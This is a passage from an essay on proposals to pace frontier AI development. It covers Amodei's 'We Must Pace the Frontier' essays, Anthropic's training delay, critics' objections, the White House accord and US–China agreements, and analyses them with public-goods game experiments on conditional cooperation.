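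Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked for the tools to slow down if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it expected that the world might one day need to pace AI progress and hoped to help develop the mechanisms for doing so. A company gives up little by offering such support. In Baranski and colleagues' mixed groups, most players did not live up to their own proposals once real contributions began.

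Amodei (2026) went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with the essay within hours, according to Trent.

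Outside evaluators would help conditional cooperators, who can match only the caution they can observe. Laboratory players usually learn exactly what their partners gave, but AI companies have a strong incentive to overstate their caution.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and pace the development of the most capable models. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and promised to wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough.

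Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei's proposed law would require. Anthropic is thus willing to wait four to six times as long if its competitors must wait too. A conditional cooperator would behave this way, but so would a company that wanted to protect its market position.

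The delay may have cost Anthropic less than it appears. Its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although a single day's rise can have many causes. Amodei also argues that responsible practices attract good staff, and that rivals adopt the same practices once they hear why candidates turned them down. If so, rivals could copy safety measures without valuing safety. This should work best for measures that cost little relative to the value of the staff they attract, and it probably would not persuade anyone to accept a long delay. However, Glöckner and colleagues found that people respond more to a leader's sacrifice, so a contribution that pays for itself may earn less goodwill.

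### Who objects, and what a fair delay would be

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but denies that the industry can be trusted to restrain itself. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf's companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), argues that these supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. It adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The experiments give some support to the point about penalties. Groups with unequal returns reached agreements by talking but often failed to contribute fully, and punishment by fellow players worked poorly in many of them. Players readily accepted binding rules that they considered fair.

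Trent suspects that pacing would protect the companies already in front. This worry resembles the laboratory conflict between equal contributions and equal earnings. If every developer waits six weeks, the leader stays ahead. The leader can call that rule fair because everyone gives up the same amount of time, while a follower can call it unfair because it preserves the gap. Asking the leader to wait longer would reduce that inequality, but the leader would then give up more by joining. If the companies disagree about who owes what, they are more likely to keep to a rule that specifies the number of days than to a general promise to be careful.

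Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects from the other side. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks its effort to lead the field speeds up a dangerous race for too little in return. In the terms of the game, Anthropic contributes some tokens but also raises the penalty for any rival that contributes. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but judges that the influence it brings justifies this. The experiments cannot settle the disagreement, because players who led never made the good more expensive for others to provide.

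### Restraint between companies and between states

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to a binding rule. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact calling for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, but that Democrats take control of Congress in January and their leaders have called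 for a bill.

A national law could bind all the American developers, including the indifferent ones, and so remove the penalty for falling behind one another, but not the penalty for falling behind China. No authority above the American and Chinese governments can fine the one that cheats, so any agreement between them would have to be in both countries' interest to keep and easy enough to check.

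The agreements between the United States and China so far require little of either side. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each government learn of dangers the other has seen, and so bring their beliefs about the risk closer together, but it does not commit either of them to slow down.

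Amodei wants the United States to seek such cooperation while keeping its export controls. In the four-developer example, a larger lead over an outsider would make *d* smaller, so the worried developers could be more cautious without waiting for everyone to join. But the same controls may persuade China that the United States wants to stay ahead. Chinese leaders could then read an American proposal for equal delays much as a trailing company would read one from the market leader.
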